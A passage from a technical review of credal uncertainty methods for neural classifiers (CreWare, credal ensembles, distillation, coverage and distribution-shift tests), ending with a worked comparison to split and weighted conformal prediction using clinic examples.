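| 1 | 0.344 to 0.656 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.449 to 0.551 | 0.455 to 0.545 | 0.995 to 1 | 0.909 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.484 to 0.516 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.9995 to 1 | 0.990 to 1 |

When the evidence is evenly split, CreWare's intervals shrink more slowly than the IDM's, as the likelihood sets for naive Bayes also did. CreWare should therefore return a single label less often when many similar cases are almost evenly divided.

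When all the similar cases agree, however, CreWare with α = 0.95 is much less cautious. One similar malignant case is enough to give a lower probability of 0.95 for malignancy. Here log(1/α) plays nearly the same role as s, so α = 0.95 corresponds to an s of only about 0.05. To match s = 1, α would have to be about 0.37.

The value 0.95 may also mislead readers who are used to 95% confidence intervals. Wilks' theorem, which links likelihood ratios to confidence levels, implies that when data are plentiful, the values of a single probability with a relative likelihood above 0.95 form an interval with only about 25% confidence. A 95% interval needs an α of about 0.15, which would widen the interval for evidence of 100 to between 0.40 and 0.60.

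*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* uses α = 0.15 in a driving simulation, where a car must judge the risk of crashing in a hazardous spot. The upper probability of a crash is 0.85 after one safe pass, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. With α = 0.95, it would be 0.05 after a single safe pass. The paper mostly uses α = 0.95 for its image experiments. Many of those experiments test only whether unfamiliar images receive higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. Sets of probabilities can rank images well even if they are far too narrow to describe which probabilities are plausible.

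The other important choice is how fast the weights fall with distance. CreWare ties this rate to the typical distance between a training example and its nearest neighbour. An example at that distance adds about 0.19 to the evidence. If all 200 neighbours are malignant and lie at twice the typical distance, together they add about 0.27, and the interval for "malignant" is 0.83 to 1. At two and a half times the typical distance they add less than 0.01, and the interval is practically 0 to 1. Intervals can therefore change from narrow to vacuous over a short distance, and there is little in the data to show where that should happen.

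The distances also depend on the features the network has learned. If training didn't require it to distinguish a new disease from ordinary moles, the new marks may lie among the moles in feature space, and CreWare would count plenty of evidence for "benign". The paper says that the method's sensitivity to embedding quality needs closer study.

### Training one network to copy an ensemble

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run because every member has to process every input. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network to reproduce an ensemble's intervals.

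The method first applies the credal wrapper to the ensemble, then summarises each box by a central distribution, the interval widths and a fraction. For the box from the eczema example, the lower probabilities are (0.38, 0.28, 0.10) and the interval widths are (0.12, 0.12, 0.24). The lower probabilities add up to 0.76, which is 0.24 short of 1. The widths add up to 0.48, so raising each lower probability by half its interval's width makes up the shortfall and gives the central distribution (0.44, 0.34, 0.22). The single network learns to output this distribution, the three widths and the fraction 0.5, from which the program can rebuild the box. For K labels this takes 2K + 1 outputs.

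The copy was less accurate and less well calibrated than the ensemble. In tests with VGG16, an image network, the ensemble classified 93.5% of test images correctly and the copy 92.2%. The ensemble's expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the copy. A system that compares the copy's top probability with a fixed threshold would therefore need to recalibrate the copy's probabilities first.

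### What took the place of the near-ignorance prior

None of these constructions starts from a near-ignorance prior. Credal Bayesian deep learning comes closest because it still uses several priors, but the IDM uses an infinite set. The ten priors centred on zero are all symmetric across labels, so with two labels, each prior gives both an average probability of exactly 0.5 before training. The set then contains a single distribution, whereas the IDM starts with an interval of 0 to 1. The predictions can differ only after training, and they could still be nearly identical for an unfamiliar photograph if they depend mostly on the priors.

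CreWare is more like the IDM in this respect, since its intervals widen toward [0, 1] as the evidence disappears. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* calls its credal sets prior-free, which is true in the sense that nobody specifies a prior distribution, but a designer still makes choices in advance that play the same role as the IDM's parameter s.

| Construction | Networks trained | Main choices behind the width |
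|---|---|---|
| Credal Bayesian | one per prior | the list of priors |
| Credal wrapper | several | number of members and their random starts |
| Credal ensembling | several | the same, and the share of members discarded |
| Interval-output networks | several | share of hard examples for the lower probabilities |
| CreDRO | several | largest assumed shift |
| Relative likelihood | several | α and the starting points |
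| Decalibration | one | α |
| CreWare | one | α and the similarity scale |
| Distillation | several, then one | those of the copied ensemble |

The width of an ensemble's probability sets is harder to justify than a value of s. Because s counts imaginary cases, readers can understand what a value of one means and repeat the calculation with two. The number of ensemble members has no comparable meaning, yet adding a member to a credal wrapper can widen the intervals and never narrows them. Wang and colleagues found that the average entropy gap of CreDRO's sets on familiar test images rose from 0.198 with five members to 0.327 with twenty.

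### Training and running times

Hofman and colleagues timed six methods with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Every method except decalibration used ten networks.

| Method | Training time | Compared with one network | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decalibration | 36 minutes | 1× | 1.5 seconds |
| Relative likelihood | 3.5 hours | 5.9× | 11.5 seconds |
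| Credal wrapper | 5.9 hours | 10× | 11.4 seconds |
| Credal ensembling | 5.9 hours | 10× | 11.4 seconds |
| Interval-output networks | 6.9 hours | 11.7× | 11.4 seconds |
| Credal Bayesian | 8.3 hours | 13.9× | 12.7 seconds |

Ensemble methods differ little in computation compared with how much any ensemble adds over a single network. The differences were also small in the CreDRO experiments, which used five networks on a faster graphics processor. An ordinary ensemble took 1.74 hours to train and CreDRO took 1.82, a 5% increase that Wang and colleagues attribute to ranking the examples in each batch. The relative-likelihood method took 7% longer than the ordinary ensemble in these tests, although it was 41% faster in Hofman and colleagues' table. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues set α to 1, which prevents early stopping.

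CreWare's computing requirements are close to those of decalibration. After training, the network processes the training photographs once more, and the program stores their embeddings. The embeddings of 45,000 photographs, with 512 numbers each, take up about 46 megabytes. Comparing each new photograph with all of them took little computation at this scale, but the work grows with the size of the training set. CreWare detected unfamiliar images about as well when as few as 1,000 cluster centres replaced the stored embeddings.

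Distillation makes prediction faster but training longer. The distilled copy processed the CIFAR-10 test images in 2.3 seconds, compared with about 11 for the five-member ensemble. But one pass through the training data took 660 seconds for the copy, slightly more than for all five ensemble members together, and the ensemble has to be trained first. Distillation therefore roughly doubles training time, which makes little sense unless the system will handle many cases.

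Turning a credal set into an uncertainty score can take much longer than producing it. In the CreDRO experiments, five networks processed the test images in about two seconds, but calculating the entropy gaps took 116 seconds for CreDRO's boxes and 308 seconds for credal ensembling's weighted averages. The entropy calculation is avoidable, since interval widths require only a subtraction and a program that returns a list of labels does not need entropies.

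Larger ensembles bring modest gains for the extra computation they need. Hofman and colleagues measured how well the credal wrapper separated CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. Going from five to twenty members raised the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.916. That gain may be worth a few extra hours of training for a clinic with a small network, but if a model cost millions to train, even a second copy may be too expensive.

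### More labels and larger models

Most of these experiments have ten labels or fewer, and several methods have trouble with 100. Wang and colleagues report no entropy-gap results for interval-output networks on CIFAR-100, because the intervals were about ten times narrower than CreDRO's and the search for the highest and lowest entropies became too difficult. The distillation study leaves problems with 100 or 1,000 labels to future work. An ensemble gives most of those labels probabilities close to zero, and Wang and colleagues expect that this could make training a copy on the interval widths unstable.

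Some uncertainty scores become impossible to compute in practice when there are many labels. The generalised Hartley measure, an older alternative to the entropy gap, involves every subset of the labels, and there are 1,024 subsets of ten labels and about 10^30 of 100. Average interval width also becomes hard to interpret. If two labels have intervals of 0 to 1 and the program rules out all the others, the average width is 0.2 with ten labels and 0.002 with 1,000, although the doctor faces the same uncertainty in both cases.

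Model size is a smaller obstacle for methods that need only one network. Hofman and colleagues applied decalibration to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and uses the similarity scores as logits. Hofman and colleagues did not have CLIP's training data, so they measured likelihood on the labelled training images of CIFAR-10. The method needs no retraining, but it still needs labelled examples of the task. The resulting set also describes only how far the ten output scores can shift, which is a much narrower range than that of the models that could have been trained on the same 400 million pairs.

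Some of the examples that Hofman and colleagues show are encouraging. With descriptions in Swahili, CLIP was right on only 9% of CIFAR-10 images, about the same as guessing, and its intervals for a photograph of a bird were wide for every class. Swahili uses the same word for "bird" and "aeroplane", which probably made the task harder. In a less encouraging medical example, BiomedCLIP, a version trained on figures from scientific articles, classified a melanoma wrongly with narrow intervals, while the general version of CLIP classified it correctly with wide ones. One image is weak evidence, but the error is consistent with the formula for decalibration, which gives a confidently wrong network narrow intervals around its wrong answer.

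Hofman and colleagues also used TabPFN, a model pretrained on about 130 million artificial data sets, which classifies the rows of a new table using labelled examples from it. They used the widths of the credal sets to choose which rows to label next. On the data sets they show, TabPFN's accuracy improved faster than when rows were chosen at random. Larger values of α worked better, up to about 0.8. With smaller values, nearly every row had a wide set, so the widths didn't show which rows were worth labelling.

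Hofman and colleagues leave credal prediction for large language models to future work. Their closest experiment uses ChaosNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, but the classifier is a small network that receives embeddings of the sentences. A language model that chooses among a few fixed answers could probably be treated like CLIP if its operator supplies the logits and some labelled examples. Free text is harder because a model that chooses each next word fragment from a list of 100,000 would need 200,000 shifts, and intervals for single fragments would give little evidence about whether the whole answer is true.

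### Whether the sets contain the true distribution

If a credal set is meant to describe which distributions are plausible, it should usually contain the true one. Researchers can rarely check this because most data sets have one label per example. For CIFAR-10H, however, about 51 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the shares of their answers serve as the true distribution. Distribution coverage is the fraction of images for which all ten shares lie within the credal set's intervals. Researchers also report the average interval width, because a vacuous set, which contains every distribution, always passes.

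Hofman and colleagues found that decalibration produced narrower sets that contained the human distribution more often (higher coverage) than those of the credal wrapper, the interval-output networks and the credal Bayesian method. It also did better than the relative-likelihood method at high coverage, and about as well at medium coverage. In its own test on the same images, CreWare kept coverage high with fairly narrow sets.

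With decalibration and CreWare, a designer can choose the trade-off between coverage and width by changing α, without retraining. An ordinary ensemble offers only one combination of the two. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged each pair of sentences, the credal wrapper and the interval-output networks reached only low coverage, while decalibration could reach almost any level. On QualityMRI, a dataset of 310 magnetic resonance images, credal ensembling produced narrower sets than decalibration but never reached high coverage.

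The human shares are an imperfect standard because they show how people interpret a tiny, blurry photograph, and 51 answers give only a rough estimate of even that. Unanimous answers also create a problem for softmax ensembles. If all 51 people answer "ship", the recorded distribution gives ship a probability of exactly 1. A softmax never outputs exactly 1, so an ensemble whose members all give ship 0.9999 would miss this distribution unless rounding removed the difference, even though its prediction is excellent. CreWare can include the distribution whenever all 200 neighbours are ships, since its upper probability for ship is then exactly 1. Part of the difference in coverage between methods may therefore come from how they treat near-certainty.

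Tabular datasets rarely have several labels for the same row, so Hofman and colleagues built a partly artificial test. They trained a random forest on real data, treated its probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them. They then gave TabPFN the new labels to learn from and checked whether its credal sets contained the forest's probabilities. The sets were small and often contained them. Unlike in CIFAR-10H, the true probabilities are known exactly for every row, but they are only as complex as a forest of trees at most five levels deep can produce. The test rows also come from the same source as the training rows, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on new kinds of rows.

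## Whether the sets widen when the data shift

If a system uses credal sets to decide when to defer, the sets have to widen as unfamiliar data lower its accuracy, and widen enough to change its answer. Suppose the clinic's program places the probability of "malignant" between 0.94 and 0.96 for a clear photograph, and between 0.75 and 1 for a poor one. The second interval is more than twelve times as wide, but every probability in it still makes "malignant" the more likely label. Under the dominance rule, the program therefore answers both times, and would refer the poor photograph to a doctor only if the interval reached down to 0.5.

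The clinic could test this by counting how often the program returns a single label and how often that label is right. Suppose it returns a single label for 90% of photographs from the old camera and is right on 95% of those. If it returns a single label for only 60% of photographs from a new camera but is still right on 95% of them, deferral is working, though more photographs need review. If it returns a single label for 85% and is right on 75% of them, the sets have widened somewhat, but each single label is now five times as likely to be wrong.

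### What a set can register

A credal set is most likely to widen when the inputs change, as they do with the clinic's new camera, because the models behind the set may disagree or the program may find few similar photographs.

A screening campaign changes how common each label is without changing how each disease looks in a photograph. Suppose half of the clinic's past marks were malignant, as were 60% of the marks with a certain appearance. If the campaign lowers the overall share to 10%, only about 14% of the marks with that appearance are now malignant. The old records still give a narrow interval around 0.6, so the program returns "malignant". The designer could widen the set in advance by allowing for any overall share from 10% to 50%. The interval would then run from 0.14 to 0.6, and the program would return both labels because of an assumption about future patients rather than anything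 in the photograph.

If the relation between appearance and disease changes, the photographs alone do not show it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this problem for lists built to contain the true label at a chosen rate, using pairs of future populations that no method can tell apart without labels. In all 180 comparisons, methods that used no new labels gave identical output for both populations. The same must hold for a fixed credal classifier, since it returns the same sets when given the same photographs. The clinic can discover the change only by obtaining new diagnoses.

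Variation in the training data can offer some protection. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) builds credal sets from several environments and several labellers. When the inputs stay the same, the set's size depends only on how much the labellers disagree, which a designer can measure. In simulations, the estimated size was off by about 0.02 even with labelling noise of up to 50%. If three hospitals in the clinic's records judge the same marks differently, a set built this way can cover that range of practice, but it would not cover a future change that falls outside the range.

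A returned list can't include a disease that was absent from training, so even a list of every known label helps only if the clinic has agreed that such a list may mean the patient has none of them.

### Corrupted images of blood cells

Timo Löhr and colleagues studied changed inputs in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, the October 2026 paper that introduced CreWare. They trained a ResNet18 on BloodMNIST, a collection of small colour images of blood cells, and tested it on copies of the test images with 11 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. At each level they compared the network's accuracy with the average width of the probability intervals.

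Accuracy fell considerably as the corruption worsened, but sets from the earlier credal methods widened only slightly. CreWare's sets widened much more. The difference was similar on CIFAR-10 with 15 types of corruption.

Most of the earlier methods measure disagreement among networks trained on the same data. Training makes these networks agree on the training images but does not ensure that they disagree on other images. If a corruption hides the detail that separates two kinds of cell, all ten networks may make the same mistake with the same confidence. Decalibration's intervals also stay narrow unless its single network becomes less confident. CreWare's sets widen whenever a corruption moves an image away from the training images in feature space, even if every network would still give the same answer.

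CreWare's result is therefore partly built into its design. The experiment shows that these corruptions move images far enough in feature space to widen the sets, which wasn't certain beforehand. But the average width doesn't show whether the widest sets belonged to the images the network misclassified.

It also doesn't show how many answers became indeterminate, though CreWare's formula allows a rough calculation. When all the nearby training examples have the same label, the lower probability of that label is α^(1/e), where e is the evidence. This drops below 0.5 only when

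e < log(1/α) / log 2.

For the usual α of 0.95, the limit on the evidence is about 0.07, well below the 0.19 that one training example adds at the typical distance between neighbours. If all 200 neighbours are malignant and equally far away, the program keeps returning "malignant" alone until they are about 2.2 times the typical distance away. With α = 0.15, the limit rises to 2.7, and the program starts returning both labels at about 1.6 times the typical distance. A system that defers whenever it has several labels would probably need the lower α.

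### Detecting foreign images

Researchers more often test whether a credal set's uncertainty score separates familiar images from images in a different collection. Löhr and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used the entropy gap as the score. The table gives the AUROC for four other collections. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain everyday objects much like those in CIFAR-10, SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes.

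| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreWare | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| CreDRO | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.920 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| Credal Bayesian | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.872 |
| Decalibration | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |

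CreWare's lead over the other methods is consistent but modest. On CIFAR-100, it ranks a familiar image as more uncertain than a foreign one in 6.9% of pairs, versus 8.2% for the credal wrapper. When Löhr and colleagues measured uncertainty by the average interval width instead of the entropy gap, CreWare still led, by 0.926 to 0.911.

The differences were much larger when the networks had learned blood cells and the foreign images were other medical pictures.

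| Method | Tissue (PathMNIST) | Skin | Retina | Breast scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreWare | 0.906 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.773 | 0.637 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| CreDRO | 0.761 | 0.603 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Decalibration | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.258 | 0.095 |

An AUROC of 0.025 means that a breast scan received a higher uncertainty score than a blood cell in only one pair out of 40, which is far worse than guessing. A laboratory that sent the most uncertain images to a person would review nearly all of its ordinary blood cells before it reached most of the breast scans. Reversing the score would fix this for breast scans but make the score fail for tissue and skin, and nobody knows in advance which kind of foreign image will arrive. Good results on CIFAR-10 are evidently a poor guide to how the ensemble methods behave on other datasets.

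Researchers also dispute whether such tests measure the right thing. Löhr and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* that uncertainty about an input's label is different from whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble or a Bayesian model concerns which label is correct, while the test concerns whether an image comes from another source. A network trained on cats and dogs might confidently label a tiger a cat, yet be uncertain about a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog. Its uncertainty about "cat" and "dog" could be reasonable in both cases, and it would still fail the test.

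Löhr and colleagues don't claim to resolve the issue. They reply that CreWare, unlike the ensemble methods, compares each image with the training data, so its sets respond directly to how foreign the image is. That seems a fair defence of CreWare, but it doesn't show what the credal set contributes. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several single-network methods as top-tier at detecting foreign inputs, and these measure distance from the training data without credal sets. The tables compare CreWare only with other credal methods, so its lead might come entirely from the distance measure.

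When a system decides whether to defer, an input's difference from the training data matters only as a sign that the answer may be wrong. A program that classifies blood cells should always defer a breast scan, because none of its labels is correct. A blood cell photograph from a new camera also differs from the training data, but the program may still classify it correctly. If the program deferred every such photograph, it would score perfectly on a test of detecting unfamiliar images, but doctors would have to classify all those photographs themselves.

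### Lists that grow, and lists that start too long

Michele Caprio and colleagues measured the returned labels themselves in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (December 2025). Their credal version normally uses three networks. To get each label's probability, a network computes a virtual count of similar training examples, adds 1, and divides by the sum of these results over all labels. The credal set contains all weighted averages of the three networks' predictions, and the program returns the shortest list of labels whose lower probability is at least 95%.

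Unlike dominance, this rule can return a long list even when the networks agree perfectly. If all three gave "benign" and "malignant" a probability of 0.5 each, the program would need both labels to reach 95%. A longer list may therefore reflect a flatter prediction rather than a wider credal set.

The table shows the average number of labels that the smallest of the four tested network types returned for familiar images, with label coverage in brackets.

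| Images | Possible labels | One network | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 1.06 (99.6%) | 1.36 (99.9%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.30 (94.9%) | 6.80 (99.8%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 34.8 (94.6%) | 98.8 (100%) |

With three networks, the lists grew on unfamiliar images by three to seven labels when there were ten possible labels, and by up to 23 when there were 100. Only one of the four network types gained 23 labels, and its lists had 73 labels on familiar CIFAR-100 images. The other three types already returned about 99 labels on those images, so their lists had almost no room to grow, and a reviewer could learn almost nothing from them. A single network came close to the 95% target with far shorter lists.

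Caprio and colleagues conclude that about three networks are enough for stable results. But for five networks they report an average of 2.13 labels on CIFAR-10 and an entropy gap of zero, which doesn't fit this pattern. The five networks include the original three, and adding networks can't shrink the set of their weighted averages, so these figures are probably a mistake.

Before returning a list, the program decides whether to abstain. It adds log2 S to the highest entropy among its S networks to get an upper limit on the entropy in the credal set. If this limit comes within a chosen margin of log2 k, the highest entropy possible with k labels, the program abstains. With ten labels and three networks, it answers only if every network's entropy is below 1.74 bits by at least the margin.

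As Caprio and colleagues note, the program can never answer when there are at least as many networks as labels. A benign-or-malignant classifier with two networks would abstain on every photograph, even if both networks were certain. The paper gives list lengths for ten networks on ten labels. The program would always abstain in that case, so those lengths must be from before it applies the abstention rule.

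When the program abstains, it reports too much aleatoric uncertainty if the lowest entropy among the networks is at least half of the upper limit, and too much epistemic uncertainty otherwise. This rule can give the wrong diagnosis for a completely unfamiliar image. If none of the three networks finds similar training examples, each gives all ten labels a probability of 0.1. The lowest entropy is then 3.32 bits and the upper limit 4.91, so the program reports too much aleatoric uncertainty. Because the networks' predictions are identical, the credal set shrinks to a single point and the entropy gap is zero.

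Some detection results are consistent with this calculation. When ResNet50 networks trained on digits received pictures of clothing, the lowest entropy in the set detected the clothing with an AUROC of 0.9999, compared with 0.986 for the entropy gap. A system built this way should probably defer based on total uncertainty, and its stated reason for deferring may be unreliable.

With ResNet50 on familiar images from CIFAR-10, the credal version was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 84.1% for an ordinary average of three such networks. But its calibration was much worse, with an expected calibration error of 18.7 percentage points against 3.7.

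### Classes withheld from training

Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, tested what happens when new classes appear. A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as papers that cite other papers, using each item's neighbours as well as its own features. Tolloso and Bacciu gave such networks an output layer that produces probability intervals. They withheld the labels of some classes during training, then checked whether items from those classes received higher uncertainty scores.

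The table gives the AUROC for the main credal network with two scores. It also gives the F1 score on familiar classes, an accuracy-like measure with a maximum of 100, for an ordinary network and the credal one. The credal network could choose a single label in two ways, and the table uses whichever did better.

| Items | Classes (withheld) | AUROC, entropy gap | AUROC, lowest entropy | F1, ordinary | F1, credal |
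|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages (Chameleon) | 5 (2) | 0.777 | 0.724 | 57.6 | 42.8 |
| Wikipedia pages (Squirrel) | 5 (2) | 0.770 | 0.739 | 46.5 | 39.7 |
| Scientific papers | 5 (2) | 0.638 | 0.658 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| Patents | 5 (2) | 0.601 | 0.708 | 53.4 | 49.3 |
| Computer scientists | 15 (4) | 0.709 | 0.866 | 95.2 | 75.4 |
| Reddit posts | 41 (11) | 0.673 | 0.664 | 79.5 | 27.3 |

The credal network had the best detection results on the first four graphs, where linked items often belong to different classes. A plain ensemble did better on the other two. Neither score was reliably better, and a designer who has never seen the new class can't tell which to use.

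The detection results probably make the credal network look better than it is. Tolloso and Bacciu chose its settings to maximise detection on validation data that contained items from the withheld classes, but chose the ordinary network's to maximise F1. A clinic preparing for an unknown disease would have no examples of it to tune on.

That difference in tuning may also explain part of the lost accuracy. Tolloso and Bacciu attribute the loss to training for robustness and to the difficulty of picking one label from a set when there are many classes. They call the decrease slight, but a fall from 79.5 to 27.3 on Reddit posts would make the network too inaccurate to use as a classifier. A designer could still use it as a detector, but would also have to train and run an ordinary network to do the classifying.

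Distance from the training data was not a reliable signal across these graphs. Tolloso and Bacciu also scored items by distance from their nearest neighbours, using the combined features from all the network's layers, and got an AUROC of 0.711 on the Squirrel pages but only 0.324 for computer scientists. CreWare's success with images may therefore not carry over to other kinds of data.

### From scores to decisions

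Of these three papers, only the one by Caprio and colleagues measures how the returned sets of labels change under shift. The other two report interval widths, uncertainty scores or the losses from decisions. Corani and Zaffalon's older experiment with congressional votes measured determinacy and accuracy under a shift, but the shift was in which votes were missing.

Artificial corruptions and images from other datasets are also easier to produce than the changes a hospital encounters. None of the three papers uses WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arose in practice. Their closest substitute is PathMNIST, whose standard test images come from different patients than its training images. Löhr and colleagues used these images, with and without added corruptions, to test decisions based on credal sets. Their program selected one probability distribution from each set, and they measured the average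 loss over the worst 1% to 20% of cases.

CreWare matched or beat the credal wrapper and two methods of risk-averse training on this measure, and its advantage grew as the corruption became more severe. The advantage depended partly on the main experiments' use of a logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, so one confident error can dominate the average. With a bounded loss, the advantage grew much less. A program that gives every label the same probability for every image also does well on the worst cases, so this measure alone is weak evidence that the right sets widened. More encouragingly, CreWare also had a lower average loss when the corruption was severe, and only a slightly higher one when it was mild.

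The same researchers simulated an emergency department in which a program had to send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carried the highest penalty. Some septic patients had unusual symptoms, and the training data included only 5% of these cases, about six patients. Compared with an ordinary network, decisions based on CreWare reduced the average penalty in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. The same decision rule with the credal wrapper also reduced the worst penalties, but it sent nearly everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the average penalty.

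CreWare did almost as well when the training data contained none of the unusual septic patients. This was because the simulation gave them features far from those of the healthy patients with unusual symptoms, so the program had little evidence near them. If the two groups had had the same features, the nearby records would have been almost all from healthy people, and CreWare would have produced a narrow interval in favour of sending the septic patients home.

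## Comparison with conformal prediction

A clinic that uses a credal classifier usually cannot say in advance how often the returned list will contain the right diagnosis. With conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, the clinic chooses what share of lists may miss the right diagnosis, such as 10%, and the method makes the lists just long enough to meet that rate on average.

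### A list from 99 held-out cases

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. For the program that sorts rashes into eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, the steps are as follows.

1. The clinic sets aside 99 diagnosed rashes that the program did not see in training.
2. For each of them, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the program did badly on that rash.
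3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (1 − 0.1) × (99 + 1) = 90 as the cut-off. Suppose this score is 0.70.
4. For a new rash, it computes the score that each label would have if it were correct, and keeps every label with a score of at most 0.70.

If the program assigns the new rash a probability of 0.48 for eczema, 0.37 for psoriasis and 0.15 for ringworm, the scores are 0.52, 0.63 and 0.85, and the list is "eczema or psoriasis".

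The method works because the score of the new rash's true label would be the hundredth score. Suppose the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Then, if no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true label is on the list.

If the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, the list is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 90%. This holds for any classifier, although a bad one will need longer lists. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) adds that, without ties, label coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out cases, so here it is at most 91%.

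### What an average leaves out

The 90% is an average over both new cases and the sets of 99 rashes that the clinic might have held out. For any one set, long-run coverage may be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The standard deviation falls to about one point with 999 held-out cases. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage in deployment can fall below the target for this reason, especially when a method uses its data inefficiently.

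The guarantee does not apply to individual patients or subgroups. If 90% of the patients are adults and their lists contain the true label 96% of the time, the lists for children could contain it only 36% of the time and the average would still be 90%. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the extreme case, in which a model has memorised 90% of the population, learned nothing about the rest, and meets a 90% target by covering exactly the 90% it has memorised.

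Nobody can generally guarantee 90% coverage for every input from a finite sample without making strong assumptions about the data or returning uselessly long lists of labels. A practical compromise is to compute a separate cut-off for each group that matters. This takes more data, because at 90% coverage a group with fewer than nine held-out cases has no finite cut-off, and every new case in it gets the full list of labels.

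In practice, conformal prediction can come close to its target coverage on average but miss it in many individual cases. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested four conformal methods on two collections of medical images, each image labelled by several people, and on one artificial data set. Each case had a distribution over labels, so they could check whether the predicted set held at least 90% of the probability. Average coverage was between 86% and 92%, close to the 90% target, but only 61% to 81% of individual cases met the target. The test is strict, because an image that 85% of people label one way and 15% another passes only if both labels are in the set.

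### Different reasons for the same list

Conformal prediction sizes its set of labels to meet a target error rate, while credal classification returns the labels that the evidence is too weak to rank. Either method can therefore return a larger set than the other.

For the group of marks in which 510 of 1,000 were malignant, the imprecise Dirichlet model returned only "malignant". If the clinic's conformal cut-off for marks is also 0.70, a conformal program using the single probability 0.51 returns both labels. The conformal list is the better warning, but it has two labels because the outcome is random, and a million more records with the same proportions would not shorten it.

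An overconfident network might give a 98% probability of being benign to a mark unlike any on record. The score for "benign" would then be 0.02, so the conformal list would contain only "benign". A credal classifier that counts similar cases would find none and return both labels. Split conformal prediction would return both only if its score took the lack of similar cases into account.

A conformal list can also be empty. Suppose a better network gives the correct label such high probabilities on held-out cases that the cut-off is 0.20. A new mark with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has scores of 0.4 and 0.6, both above the cut-off, so neither label stays on the list. An empty list is a useful warning that no label was typical, but the mark may be either ambiguous or unfamiliar. It would be dangerous for a program to treat an empty list as "no disease".

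Hüllermeier and Waegeman also point out that conformal prediction involves no loss function. The clinic specifies an error rate and accepts whatever list lengths result. By contrast, a program that chooses its list to maximise a score such as u65 weighs the value of a shorter list against the risk of leaving out the true label. A clinic that knows how much worse a missed label is than a longer list may prefer to maximise a score, while one that has to report an error rate may prefer conformal prediction.

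### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study with tabular data, set a coverage target of 90%. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data, but from 12% to 100% at test time. Checking the prediction sets on data from before the shift evidently gave little warning of these failures.

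Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, can restore the coverage guarantee when only the mix of inputs changes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* explains that this method requires knowing the density ratio, which is how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

Suppose 90 of the clinic's 99 held-out photographs are sharp and nine are blurred, and every blurred one has a higher score than every sharp one. The 90th smallest score is then the highest score among the sharp photographs, so the lists miss the true label for nearly all new blurred photographs. If a new camera makes half of all photographs blurred, coverage falls to about 50%. The clinic can correct for this by counting each blurred held-out photograph ten times, because the ratio of blurred to sharp has risen from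 1:10 to 1:1. The held-out weights then add up to 180, and a new blurred photograph adds 10, for a total of 190. The cut-off becomes the score at which the running total of weights reaches 171, which is 90% of 190. This is the highest score among the blurred held-out photographs.

If the new camera produced a kind of image absent from the held-out set, the new image's own weight would far outweigh all the others combined, and the list would contain every label. Weighted conformal prediction is then as cautious as a near-ignorance prior, but only if the clinic already knows that the image is of a new kind. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that these weights depend on the data distribution, which the clinic would normally have to estimate. Related methods handle a change in how common the labels are, as in the clinic's screening campaign, as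 long as each disease still looks the same.

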